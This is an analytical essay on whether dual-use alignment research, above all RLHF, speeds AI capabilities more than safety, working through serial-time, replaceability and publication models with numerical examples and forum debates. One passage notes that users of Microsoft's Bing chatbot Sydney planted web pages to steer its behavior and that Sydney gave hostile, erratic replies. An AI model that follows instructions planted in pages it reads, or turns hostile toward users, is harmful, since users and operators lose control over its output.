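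We can also estimate how much parallel safety work would make up for lost time. With the 40-year spread, the serial work has a 50 percent chance of being ready in time. Suppose the parallel work has an independent 60 percent chance, so that the chance of success, which requires both, is 30 percent. A project that brings AGI two years closer lowers the serial work's chance to 45 percent. To keep the chance of success at 30 percent, it must raise the parallel work's chance to about 67 percent. That would be hard for one project but is conceivable for a large research program.

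Now suppose that the world has a 98 percent chance of finishing the parallel work anyway. Even a project that raised that chance to 100 percent could not make up for bringing AGI more than about five months closer. So Soares's conclusion depends heavily on his claim that parallel labor is not the bottleneck. People who think that alignment is short of competent researchers of every kind can accept his distinction and still reject his verdict on most dual-use projects.

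Work on the longest chain is a much better trade, since each week it saves offsets a week of earlier AGI. A theoretical result that brought AGI a month closer but shortened the chain by three months would gain two months, worth about 0.4 points. This is one reason Soares is more favorable toward agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have and pursue goals, even where it might advance capabilities.

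### Is theory serial and observation parallel?

Before Soares's note, Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, listed "serial depth" among several considerations that make some work more valuable early and other work more valuable late. Soares added a claim about which alignment research has this depth. He thinks observing how current models behave is mostly parallel, because many people can do it at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization is mostly serial. He compares finding these concepts to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to spend years rethinking the basics. In his reading of history, a field often first forms around slightly wrong concepts, and a new generation trained on those concepts later replaces them. If alignment needs three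 such rounds, even 25 years is an optimistic estimate of how long it will take.

In a second note, Soares observed that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Each new one tends to pursue a new direction instead of speeding up the others, though he guessed that good support could make any one of them about twice as fast. If every direction takes 30 years to reach a solution, adding a hundred researchers won't produce one sooner than 30 years after the first researcher started.

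However, research directions differ in length, as Soares admits, and a larger field is more likely to include someone on a short one. Suppose each direction would succeed after somewhere between 20 and 40 years, with every length in that range equally likely. A single researcher would need 30 years on average. With nine researchers on independent paths, the first to succeed would take 22 years on average, and with 99, a little over 20. Adding researchers therefore saves much serial time at first, but almost none once the field is large.

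One commenter objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. A reply accepted the contrast but put alignment on the theory side for now, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once someone has worked out a framework, large numbers of engineers could help implement it. This is plausible, but it means the 25-year figure applies to the theory stage, and people disagree about whether the field has to go through that stage. *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* took Soares's claim as a challenge and invited suggestions for dividing up deep theoretical work.

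The other half of the division is also doubtful, because interpretability has serial steps too. Researchers had to discover how to interpret transformers, the networks behind modern language models, before many people could apply the method. Some steps also need stronger models. One commenter pointed out that the features in a deep network trained on ImageNet are mostly interpretable, whereas nobody can make much sense of what a small network trained on handwritten digits has learned.

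Suppose a piece of safety work can't begin until a certain kind of model exists, and then takes six years. To finish before AGI, the work needs a gap of at least six years between that model and AGI. Research that brings both forward by two years leaves the gap unchanged, while research that brings only the earlier model forward widens it. Soares's imaginary capabilities researcher is right about this kind of work. But bringing AGI forward by two years still leaves two fewer years for theory that needs no model, so the researcher's case depends on there being little such theory left to do. Some of Soares's critics believe this. One described alignment as an advanced subtopic of AI research that only becomes workable after more progress on AI itself.

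### Chains on the capability side

If AGI also depends on a chain of steps, a project brings it closer only by shortening that chain. Suppose AGI has to wait for five years of data-center construction. If a method saves researchers effort but doesn't reduce the computing power they need, it won't change the date, however much it contributes to capabilities. One commenter asked Soares whether he had a serial model of capability research too, and guessed that he would expect AGI to need few further serial steps. Another thought that scaling up models was nearly the only research that affected timelines, in which case work on prompting or interpretability would bring AGI hardly any closer.

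This weakens the argument for some projects more than others. A better interpretability tool may well not make AGI arrive any sooner. RLHF is harder to justify, because the money it brings in can pay for data centers, which would be part of the chain in the example.

### Methods that only have to last until the next model

Soares's model also assumes that alignment requires the full 1,000 person-years. Several commenters thought that a less rigorous approach might be enough for systems within a certain range of ability. One proposed an "alignment escape velocity", in which researchers would align the present generation of AI, use it to help work out how to align the next, and finish before anyone built the next one.

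The outcome would then depend on a series of short deadlines rather than a single 25-year chain, and the spacing between generations would matter more than the date of AGI. Suppose a new generation arrives every 12 months, and the methods for it take 10 months to develop and cannot be started until the previous generation exists. A project that brought the whole series forward by two years would do no harm, but one that cut every interval by a fifth would be disastrous, because it would leave only 9.6 months for 10 months of work.

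Soares rejects this picture because he expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the methods that kept it aligned do not. Methods that worked on the previous generation would give little protection. The commenter who proposed escape velocity expected at least a few years between an AI with ordinary human ability and one comparable to the mathematician John von Neumann. Another commenter thought the sharp left turn was a leftover from older theories of sudden takeoff. If improvement is gradual, dual-use research that makes today's methods work better is much more likely to be net positive than the toy model suggests.

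### What AI did to mathematics in 2026

Soares used mathematics as his model of slow, serial work, but in 2026 AI systems did some mathematics very quickly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics about 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 agent-years of work.

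The proof had steps that depended on earlier ones, so the work was not simply 10,000 attempts side by side. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result to build on. Later they collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. These steps took days, where human mathematicians might have needed years. Soares's 25 serial years are years at human speed, so faster researchers shorten a chain even if none of its steps can run in parallel.

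But the agents joined a longer line of research near its end. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the central strategy to two mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. While most of their field used computer-assisted methods, Martínez-Zoroa developed a purely analytic approach in a 2021 dissertation. By 2023 the pair had shown that a fluid without viscosity could blow up under a badly behaved force, using a solution built from an infinite cascade of layers. The AI supplied the remaining step by finding a similar cascade that kept the force smooth. Soares thinks that new ways of seeing a problem take serial time, and in this case the new way came from two people working outside the field's main approach.

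The agents also had an official problem statement to work from. It has four versions. Two would mean that the equations always behave well, and the other two that they can break down. OpenAI assigned the opposing versions to separate groups. Another AI model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alignment has no official problem statement. In the discussion under Soares's note, one commenter stressed that a deductive proof can't settle whether a given system is aligned, although theorems about more abstract questions might help.

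The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is stronger evidence against Soares, because AI supplied some of the ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter from Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic who found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge chose the direction, which combined two very different ideas from a simplified setting. Claude then went far beyond this, making what Alpöge describes as tens of astonishing suggestions, including one to repeat a certain transformation √X times for a sum of length X. According to the letter, the work ran from October 6 to November 16, less than six weeks. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, though some of those predictions were stale. This is a reason to be wary of confident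 estimates of how many years a chain of theoretical work will take.

Even so, people may not yet have the understanding that Soares thinks alignment requires. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checked code that no human had read through, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), written before both proofs, treats theory building as separate from problem solving and at least as important. Tao, a mathematician, thinks that working a result into its natural form within the established theory is the slowest stage of mathematics and the one AI can help with least. He also says that AI's successes depend on theories that people built and rebuilt over centuries.

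Tao's claim is partly about how long a community takes to agree. Alignment might not need that agreement, because a small group that understood a system well enough to control it wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the field. The group would still need to know which properties the system should have, whereas mathematicians have known exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says since 1859.

If AI systems become able to find those concepts, the deadline changes again. Suppose they complete dependent steps ten times as fast as people, so a 25-year chain takes them two and a half years. The gap between the first AI that can do this work safely and the first AI that could cause a catastrophe must then be at least two and a half years, or less if people have already completed some of the steps. Capability research that brings both forward equally doesn't change the gap, but research that shortens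 it from three years to two would be as fatal as the two lost years in Soares's model.

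## What would have happened anyway: replaceability and the case of RLHF

Whether a project reduces risk on net depends only on the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Its ratio of safety to capability counts everything it produces, so the ratio must be corrected for replaceability, the degree to which others would have produced the same results anyway, and how soon.

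Suppose a project adds Δs to safety and Δc to capability, and that a share r_s of the safety effect and a share r_c of the capability effect would have come anyway. The ratio to compare with the benchmark is then

Δs(1 − r_s) / Δc(1 − r_c)

Suppose a project adds 10 units of safety and 4 of capability, a ratio of 2.5. Few other people are working on the safety problem it solves, so r_s is 25 percent, but several companies are close to finding the capability improvement, so r_c is 80 percent. The project's own contribution is then 7.5 units of safety and 0.8 of capability, which raises the ratio to about 9.4. If the benchmark is 5, the project passes only after this correction.

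Now suppose that 80 percent of both effects would have happened without the project. The project is then responsible for only 2 units of safety and 0.8 of capability, but the ratio is still 2.5, so the project still fails. When others would have produced the same share of both effects, a project's net effect is smaller, but it doesn't switch between harmful and beneficial.

The correction can also count against a project. Suppose 80 percent of the safety effect would have come anyway, but only 25 percent of the capability effect. Then 2 units of safety and 3 of capability remain, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.67. This could happen if many teams were about to solve the same safety problem and one of them solved it first with a powerful training method that nobody else was going to find.

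### Why the two shares might differ

A single method usually has both effects. If someone else would have published it a month later, r_s and r_c are about the same. They differ when the method has a substitute for one purpose but not the other. For example, companies might be able to make their products just as attractive with a cruder technique, from which safety researchers would learn nothing.

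People often assume, without giving a reason, that the good effects of their work depend on them and the bad effects are inevitable. In the retrospective *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026), a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, blames much of the field's contribution to AI capabilities on wishful reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. One commenter on the post called this common assumption "a kind of accounting fraud".

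The "others" who would have done the work may also be future AI systems. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* responds to a common argument against research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. The argument is that if alignment goes well, people can leave this research to aligned AI. The post argues that people could also leave much alignment research to AI, so the value of alignment research needs a similar discount. An AI that can do safety research can probably do capability research too, which would raise both r_s and r_c.

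### Replacement with a delay

Even when others would have found a result anyway, they would usually have found it later, so what people do with it in the meantime matters. Suppose AGI is N years away, others would have found the result D years later, and its effects build up evenly for as long as people use it. The share of the effects that would have happened anyway is then 1 − D/N. For example, if AGI is ten years away and others would have found the result two years later, 80 percent of its effects would have happened anyway.

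For capabilities, the effect of getting a method sooner can be measured by how much sooner AGI arrives. If a method makes capability research 5 percent faster, having it two years sooner adds a tenth of a year of progress, so AGI arrives about five weeks sooner. Without the project, the world would eventually get the method too, but it would stay about five weeks behind.

How much those two years help safety depends on the research that people build on the result. If the result is the first step in the longest chain of dependent safety work, the whole chain could finish two years sooner, which is well worth AGI arriving five weeks sooner. If safety researchers can't use the result until stronger models exist, they may gain nothing from having it early, and the project will still have brought AGI five weeks closer.

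The length of the delay is usually unknown, because once someone publishes a result, nobody else has to discover it. Ngo mentions an exception in which a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, Janus didn't publicize it widely for fear of speeding up capabilities. The idea spread anyway, but if publicity would have made it mainstream at once, Janus's decision delayed it by over a year.

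### How RLHF developed

The dispute over RLHF is largely about replaceability. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

Christiano regarded RLHF as a first step. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what a very capable AI does. He wanted to work on remedies such as iterated amplification, which gives human judges AI assistants to help them evaluate more than they could alone. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems.

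The first project, published in 2017, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but a team under Geoffrey Irving completed it in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some team members went on to apply the method, which led to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

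ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew on a second project with a safety rationale: WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo recalls John Schulman, who was working on WebGPT, explaining that models would be more honest if they could look things up. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Irving, meanwhile, had moved to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had doubted that the method would work, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," in a remark that Ngo quotes.

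### Christiano's defense

Christiano argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before implementing the basic solutions. A warning that RLHF won't fix some speculative problem persuades few people if nobody has tried RLHF. Building the system also shows which predicted failures occur. Much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if AI systems needed an impossibly large number of human judgments to learn from, so finding out that they didn't helped researchers choose better problems. Later proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. He didn't think all RLHF research was good on net, and wanted each project to address an important failure.

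As for the downsides, he wrote in January 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more to companies over time, but he also expected it to become more certain that someone would develop it. He thought avoiding RLHF would slow progress at first but make it faster and more abrupt later, when people realized how capable the models were.

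Christiano also argued that the incidental progress from safety research should generally be a small part of AI progress overall, unless the details of a case show otherwise. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each person added to a crowded field contributes less than the last. This is a reasonable starting point, but it fits RLHF less well than most safety research, because the team deliberately developed the method until it was ready for products.

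In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He called them wild guesses, and they cover only his own contribution, which is much smaller than the effect of RLHF as a method.

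### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged this in the comments. He wrote that he had spent two years arguing that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited at least half of that to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

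Christiano thought the figure was far too high. AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google and Microsoft, the surprising success of transformers and much else. He objected that if each cause got this much credit, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment actually varied.

Habryka answered with a rough calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by the large technology companies. He guessed that the total could differ by about half from one year to another, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that amount, a share he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

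Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept a rise of 2 to 5 percent. He also corrected his own objection, noting that the variances of independent causes add up but their effects don't. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

He then guessed that a 2 to 5 percent rise in total investment might bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it would go directly toward AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race completely. For both reasons, Habryka's estimate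 was 8 to 16 weeks.

To see what these estimates imply for risk, we can use the illustration from the discussion of calendar time, in which safety work might finish anywhere from 20 years before AGI to 20 years after it, with every margin equally likely:

| Estimate | AGI arrives sooner by | Loss in chance of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work in 2017–2020 | A few days | 0.03 (for four days) |
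| Christiano, for a 2–5% rise in investment | 1–2 weeks | 0.05–0.10 |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.05–0.19 |
| Habryka, for ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.4–0.8 |

Even Habryka's estimate is small enough that a substantial safety benefit could outweigh it. But the table leaves out his main worry, that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and expected regulation to be harder once both were committed. Another commenter suggested it would be easier, since large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors.

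The percentages also depend on total AI investment. One commenter calculated that if four technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each would be paying for about 55,000 people, when these companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. If that were the total, $10 billion would be a 20 percent increase. Extending Christiano's conversion linearly would then give 8 to 10 weeks, which is close to Habryka's figure even without his multiplier. So Christiano and Habryka disagreed over timelines partly because they had different views of how much AI investment there was.

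Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far. He thought that without ChatGPT, people would still soon have noticed how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought the rise in investment forward by only four months, his conversion implies that it brought AGI at most two or three days closer.

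However, OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4. GPT-4 could have drawn investors' attention if ChatGPT hadn't, but we can't infer from this what would have happened if nobody had developed RLHF. To estimate that, we need to know how well another training method would have worked.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He attributed its impact more to its design as an assistant for ordinary users, how easy it was to try, and the public's surprise at how much models had improved since GPT-3.

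Christiano's evidence was head-to-head comparisons he had seen of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used supervised training for 002 and RLHF for 003, and the difference was real but modest. Users disagreed. One commenter had run small Turing tests (conversations testing whether people can tell a machine from a human) with 002 and found it unimpressive, but noticed the day ChatGPT came out that it was much better at dialogue. Another found ChatGPT about as good as 003, with a worse interface.

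The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have used different pretraining data for 003, or improved it in other ways. More importantly, OpenAI had also used human ratings to train 002, by having it imitate the model outputs that reviewers rated highest. Some people count this as a form of RLHF. The comparison therefore measures what reinforcement learning against a reward model adds to a model that human ratings have already improved. If nobody had worked on learning from human feedback, 002 might not have existed either.

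Ngo cites a stronger result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Reviewers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo assumes the larger model had supervised training, but the sentence he quotes mentions only GPT-3. If it was ordinary GPT-3, the result shows that RLHF is much better than no fine-tuning, which Christiano never denied. Beth Barnes, whom Ngo credits in a footnote, also thinks the result was probably inflated because the small model had been trained to please those same reviewers.

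Another comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka, relying on the writer Gwern's guesses about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, argued that it showed what the best alternative to RLHF could do after a few months of work, and he called the result "economically unviable".

In reply, another commenter blamed poor supervised training. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and its users planted pages to steer its behavior. Habryka agreed that bad data might explain the difference but remained skeptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone.

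One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. This would explain the modest gap between 002 and 003 on ordinary tasks and the large gap between ChatGPT and Sydney under attack. It would also mean RLHF mattered more commercially than Christiano believed in January 2023, since a large company's decision to release a chatbot depends heavily on how badly the chatbot can misbehave. Hassabis's remark about chatbots supports the same conclusion. But none of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison, so we can't use it to estimate what share of ChatGPT's success a supervised version would have had.

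### Who counts as "someone else"?

If no substitute was good enough, the capability effect was replaceable only if others would have developed RLHF. Habryka was not certain they would have. By his account, no other capabilities laboratory built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

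Christiano replied that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka thought this was weak evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no connection to Christiano's circle. DeepMind's Sparrow team is not a clear example, because Irving had led the corresponding work at OpenAI.

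Ngo sees the same pattern across the field. He expects that the people who launched ChatGPT told themselves someone else would do it if they didn't. But the people most likely to do so were other researchers with safety motives, who were justifying their own work the same way.

Suppose team A develops a method in 2020. Teams B and C would otherwise have developed it in 2021 and 2022, and a company with no interest in safety would have done so in 2025. If only A had abstained, the method would have come one year later. If only B or only C had abstained, it would have come at the same time. Each team can truthfully say that it made little difference, but if all three had abstained, the method would have come five years later.

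The opposite error is also possible. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that if a company needs both of its founders, each is responsible for the company's whole effect under this method, and their effects add up to twice the company's.

The right value of r therefore depends on whose decision it is. A researcher whose choice influences nobody else should use the one-year delay. A funder deciding whether to support all three teams should use the five-year delay, and so should team A if its refusal would persuade B and C to stop. Ngo advises researchers to assume they are choosing on behalf of many people, partly because others will copy them or reason the same way. That is good advice for prominent researchers, but it would lead a student whose example nobody follows to overestimate the effect of abstaining.

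### Does replaceable mean neutral?

One commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF must have been net neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and otherwise net negative because of its effect on capabilities.

Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would have no effect on AGI either, since companies would have done it for other purposes. He thought that most work in science and engineering mainly makes results arrive sooner. If RLHF wasn't replaceable, the harm it did to safety by speeding up capabilities would still have to be weighed against its benefits.

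He was right on both points. A replaceable result is neutral only if others would have produced it at the same time and in the same form. If r is 80 percent for both effects, a fifth of each remains, and the sign of the net effect stays the same. But his answer applies equally to the harm. If having RLHF early helped safety research, it could also have helped companies. To change the sign, he needs the capabilities effect to be more replaceable than the safety effect (r_c > r_s).

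He gave a reason to think it was. OpenAI's safety team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and he expected others would have developed it once it was. Suppose a team completes a method ten years before AGI. Safety researchers can use it immediately, but it has no commercial value for three years, and others would have developed it after four. Safety researchers have the method for ten years instead of six, so r_s is 60 percent. Companies benefit from it for seven years instead of six, so r_c is about 86 percent. For a project with 10 units of safety and 4 of capability, spread evenly over those years, the corrected ratio of safety to capability is 7 instead of 2.5.

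The result depends on safety researchers using the method in the early years. If they also can't use it until year three, they gain one year out of seven, just as the companies do, and the ratio falls back to 2.5. If they can't use it until year four, the project does nothing for safety but still speeds up capabilities.

Christiano conceded that something like this had happened. He thought the strongest argument against his work's impact was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

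This objection is stronger than the claim that RLHF was harmful because it made money. It removes much, but not all, of the head start that the safety argument for RLHF depends on. Researchers still learned early that models could learn from a practical amount of human feedback, and they gained experience in applying it. Whether that was worth AGI arriving a few days or a few months earlier depends on how much those lessons changed later safety research.

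### Looking back from 2026

By August 2026 people knew far more about what had followed RLHF, but they still disagreed about its effect. Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He thinks the more principled oversight methods that were supposed to follow RLHF have mostly never arrived, and that Anthropic instead gave AI systems more and more of the work of checking AI. He still isn't confident that faster capabilities have been bad for the world. He argues more firmly that people who produce the opposite of what they intended shouldn't be trusted with great power.

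Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI that is hard for people to evaluate, defended RLHF in the comments. He argued that without a simple method like RLHF to compare against, researchers who got good results from debate couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or only the human ratings. He agreed that alignment research had made AI more profitable and said he would change course if it had made things worse overall, but he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

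Marks pointed out that the situation could be worse. Today's models could do great damage but mostly don't, they reason in text that people can monitor, and they are useful for tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. But he attributed much of this to developers building on language models, which is only partly due to RLHF. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of it down to luck. He replied that he doesn't think anyone can reliably judge the counterfactuals that a careful accounting would require.

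Another commenter, Raemon, argued that commercially useful safety work is probably "worse than useless" unless someone can give a specific reason to think otherwise. Companies will eventually solve problems that are obvious and cost them money. If safety researchers solve those problems sooner, dangerous AI also comes sooner. The solutions then arrive about as far ahead of dangerous AI as they would have anyway, but people have fewer years to work on less obvious problems.

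A reply pointed out that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for governments to halt AI development until it is solved. There may then not be enough time to solve the problem after it appears, so starting earlier might help. The reply accepted a weaker version of Raemon's argument, that work on obvious problems changes less than it seems to because other people will also respond to them. In the formula, r_s and r_c are both high for such work, but r_s is low for safety problems that companies have little reason to solve.

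None of these commenters gave a new estimate in weeks or dollars, and one of them wished that someone would attempt an accounting "using numbers instead of just vibes". AI investment has grown enormously since 2023, and Ngo cites a figure that it accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But this growth can't be used to make such an estimate, because it would look the same whether ChatGPT caused the boom or only started it a few months early. Researchers could train the same base model with and without RLHF and measure which version people would pay for, but they can't observe how investors would have reacted to the version without RLHF in 2022, or when a company outside this circle of researchers would have developed RLHF.

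## How publication and later use change the sign

Whether a project reduces risk on net also depends on what other people do with its results, which a fixed safety-to-capability ratio leaves out. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner described research as a game in which each discovery makes others possible.

### A race through a tree of technologies

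The players start with today's knowledge and unlock new technologies, reaching each one faster when they have more of its prerequisites. A few of the technologies are versions of superintelligent AI, some safe and some unsafe. The race ends as soon as anyone unlocks one of these, because the hastiest developers then start building it. Humanity wins if the first version unlocked is safe.

The difficulty is that the players want different things. Pure researchers want to unlock as much as possible, and companies want whatever is profitable. Reckless developers head for the nearest superintelligence, safe or not. Others want a safe one but struggle to coordinate. A game might go like this:

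1. A safety researcher finds a method for working out why a model fails, and publishes it.
2. A company uses the method to repair its AI agents, which then sell well.
3. The company spends the revenue on larger models, while pure researchers use the method to design a better architecture.
4. The new architecture is one step from unsafe superintelligence, and a reckless developer takes that step.

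The safety researcher had hoped to use the method to check models' goals, but that needed two more discoveries. If it had needed none, publishing the method might have advanced safety before it advanced capabilities.

Steiner calls a technology good if getting it for free would improve the chance of winning, given what people have already unlocked and how the players behave. To see how much this matters, suppose developers who get the method reach unsafe superintelligence one year sooner. Safety researchers who get it reach safe superintelligence four years sooner, but only if they already have a theory of which goals to look for. The method then moves safe superintelligence forward, relative to unsafe, by these amounts:

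| | Everyone gets the method | Only safety researchers get it |
|---|---|---|
| The theory exists | 3 years | 4 years |
| The theory doesn't exist | −1 year | 0 years |

No single ratio describes this method, because its safety value depends on another discovery and its capability effect depends on who has it.

Steiner advises strong players to take the shortest path to safe superintelligence that doesn't pass too close to an unsafe one, and weak players to guess which approach to AI will dominate and do research that favors the safe version of it. Both strategies require some knowledge of the tree, which nobody knows in detail. Steiner suggests asking who else would like to use a result, and worries less about making existing products 5 percent better than about unlocking entirely new abilities.

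One safety paper can add noticeably to the research on its topic, even though hundreds of thousands of people work in AI. Steiner counted only about 50 papers on robustness at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more good paper would add about a fiftieth. Most of those papers dealt with present-day applications, whereas safety researchers pick problems they expect to matter for superintelligence, so Steiner guesses that the effective number of papers is about ten. This estimate is very rough, but it is a fair reply to Christiano's argument that safety researchers' incidental contributions to capabilities should be small because the researchers are few.

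### Publishing as a separate decision

Those who publish their research gain money and prestige, which help them do more of it, but everyone else can then build on their work. Sharing a result privately is a third option, between publishing it and never doing the research.

To decide whether to publish, a researcher should compare publication with private sharing. Suppose a published result would add Δs to safety and Δc to capability. If the researcher shares it only with a chosen group, a share a of the safety effect and a share b of the capability effect still happen. Publishing it then lowers risk only if

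(1 − a)Δs / (1 − b)Δc

exceeds the benchmark ratio.

Suppose publishing a result would add 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, and the benchmark is a ratio of 5. Publishing easily passes if the only alternative is to discard the result. But suppose 40 people do nearly all the work that could use it for safety, and sending it only to them achieves 80 percent of the safety effect and 10 percent of the capability effect. Publishing it would then add only 2 more units of safety and 0.9 of capability. That ratio of 2.2 is below the benchmark, so the researcher should keep the result within the group.

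Now suppose the field is young and most of the people who could use the result haven't joined yet, so private sharing achieves only 30 percent of the safety effect. Publishing adds 7 units of safety and 0.9 units of capability, a ratio of 7.8, so it is the better choice.

A result shared privately can also leak. At a benchmark of 5, where one unit of capability cancels five units of safety, the result in the 40-reader case is worth 5 units of pure safety research if published and 7.5 if it stays in the group. In the worst outcome, it leaks to developers but not to the remaining safety researchers, and is worth 3. Private sharing is still better on average unless the chance of such a leak is above about 56 percent.

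Steiner is nevertheless skeptical of secret research, arguing that secrets lose their value quickly and that researchers should usually work on something else if a result would be bad for other people to know. Steiner makes exceptions for researchers who learn something surprising partway through and for organizations close to building superintelligence. This view in effect assumes that a is usually low, because a few readers can't do much with a result. That seems right for work that needs many people, but less so for a finding that only a handful of laboratories could apply.

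### How much a safety venture may leak

A larger organization can ask how much capability knowledge it can afford to release each year. Gooen and Shovelain answer this with a second model, of a venture that tries to make sure friendly AI comes first. Other people also produce safety and capability research every year, at steady rates. For the safety work to finish before AGI arrives, the venture's leakage must stay below

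(the venture's safety output + everyone else's safety output) / friendliness ratio − everyone else's capability output

The friendliness ratio is F/G, the remaining safety work divided by the remaining capability work. The formula comes from requiring that the safety work take fewer years than the capability work.

In the running example, 2,000 units of safety and 200 of capability remain, and the rest of the world produces 100 and 20 a year. A venture that produces 150 units of safety a year can leak up to (150 + 100)/10 − 20 = 5 units of capability a year without capability work finishing first. At that limit, both kinds of work take eight years. A venture that produces 300 can leak 20 a year, and one that produces 100 can leak nothing. If it produces less than 100, capability work finishes first even without leaks.

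The limit on leaks falls as outside capability work grows. If others produce 25 units a year instead of 20, the venture with 150 units of safety cannot leak anything without exceeding the limit. Starting late also increases the safety work needed each year. After five years without the venture, 1,500 units of safety and 100 of capability would remain to be done, and even a venture that leaked nothing would need to produce 200 units of safety a year instead of 100.

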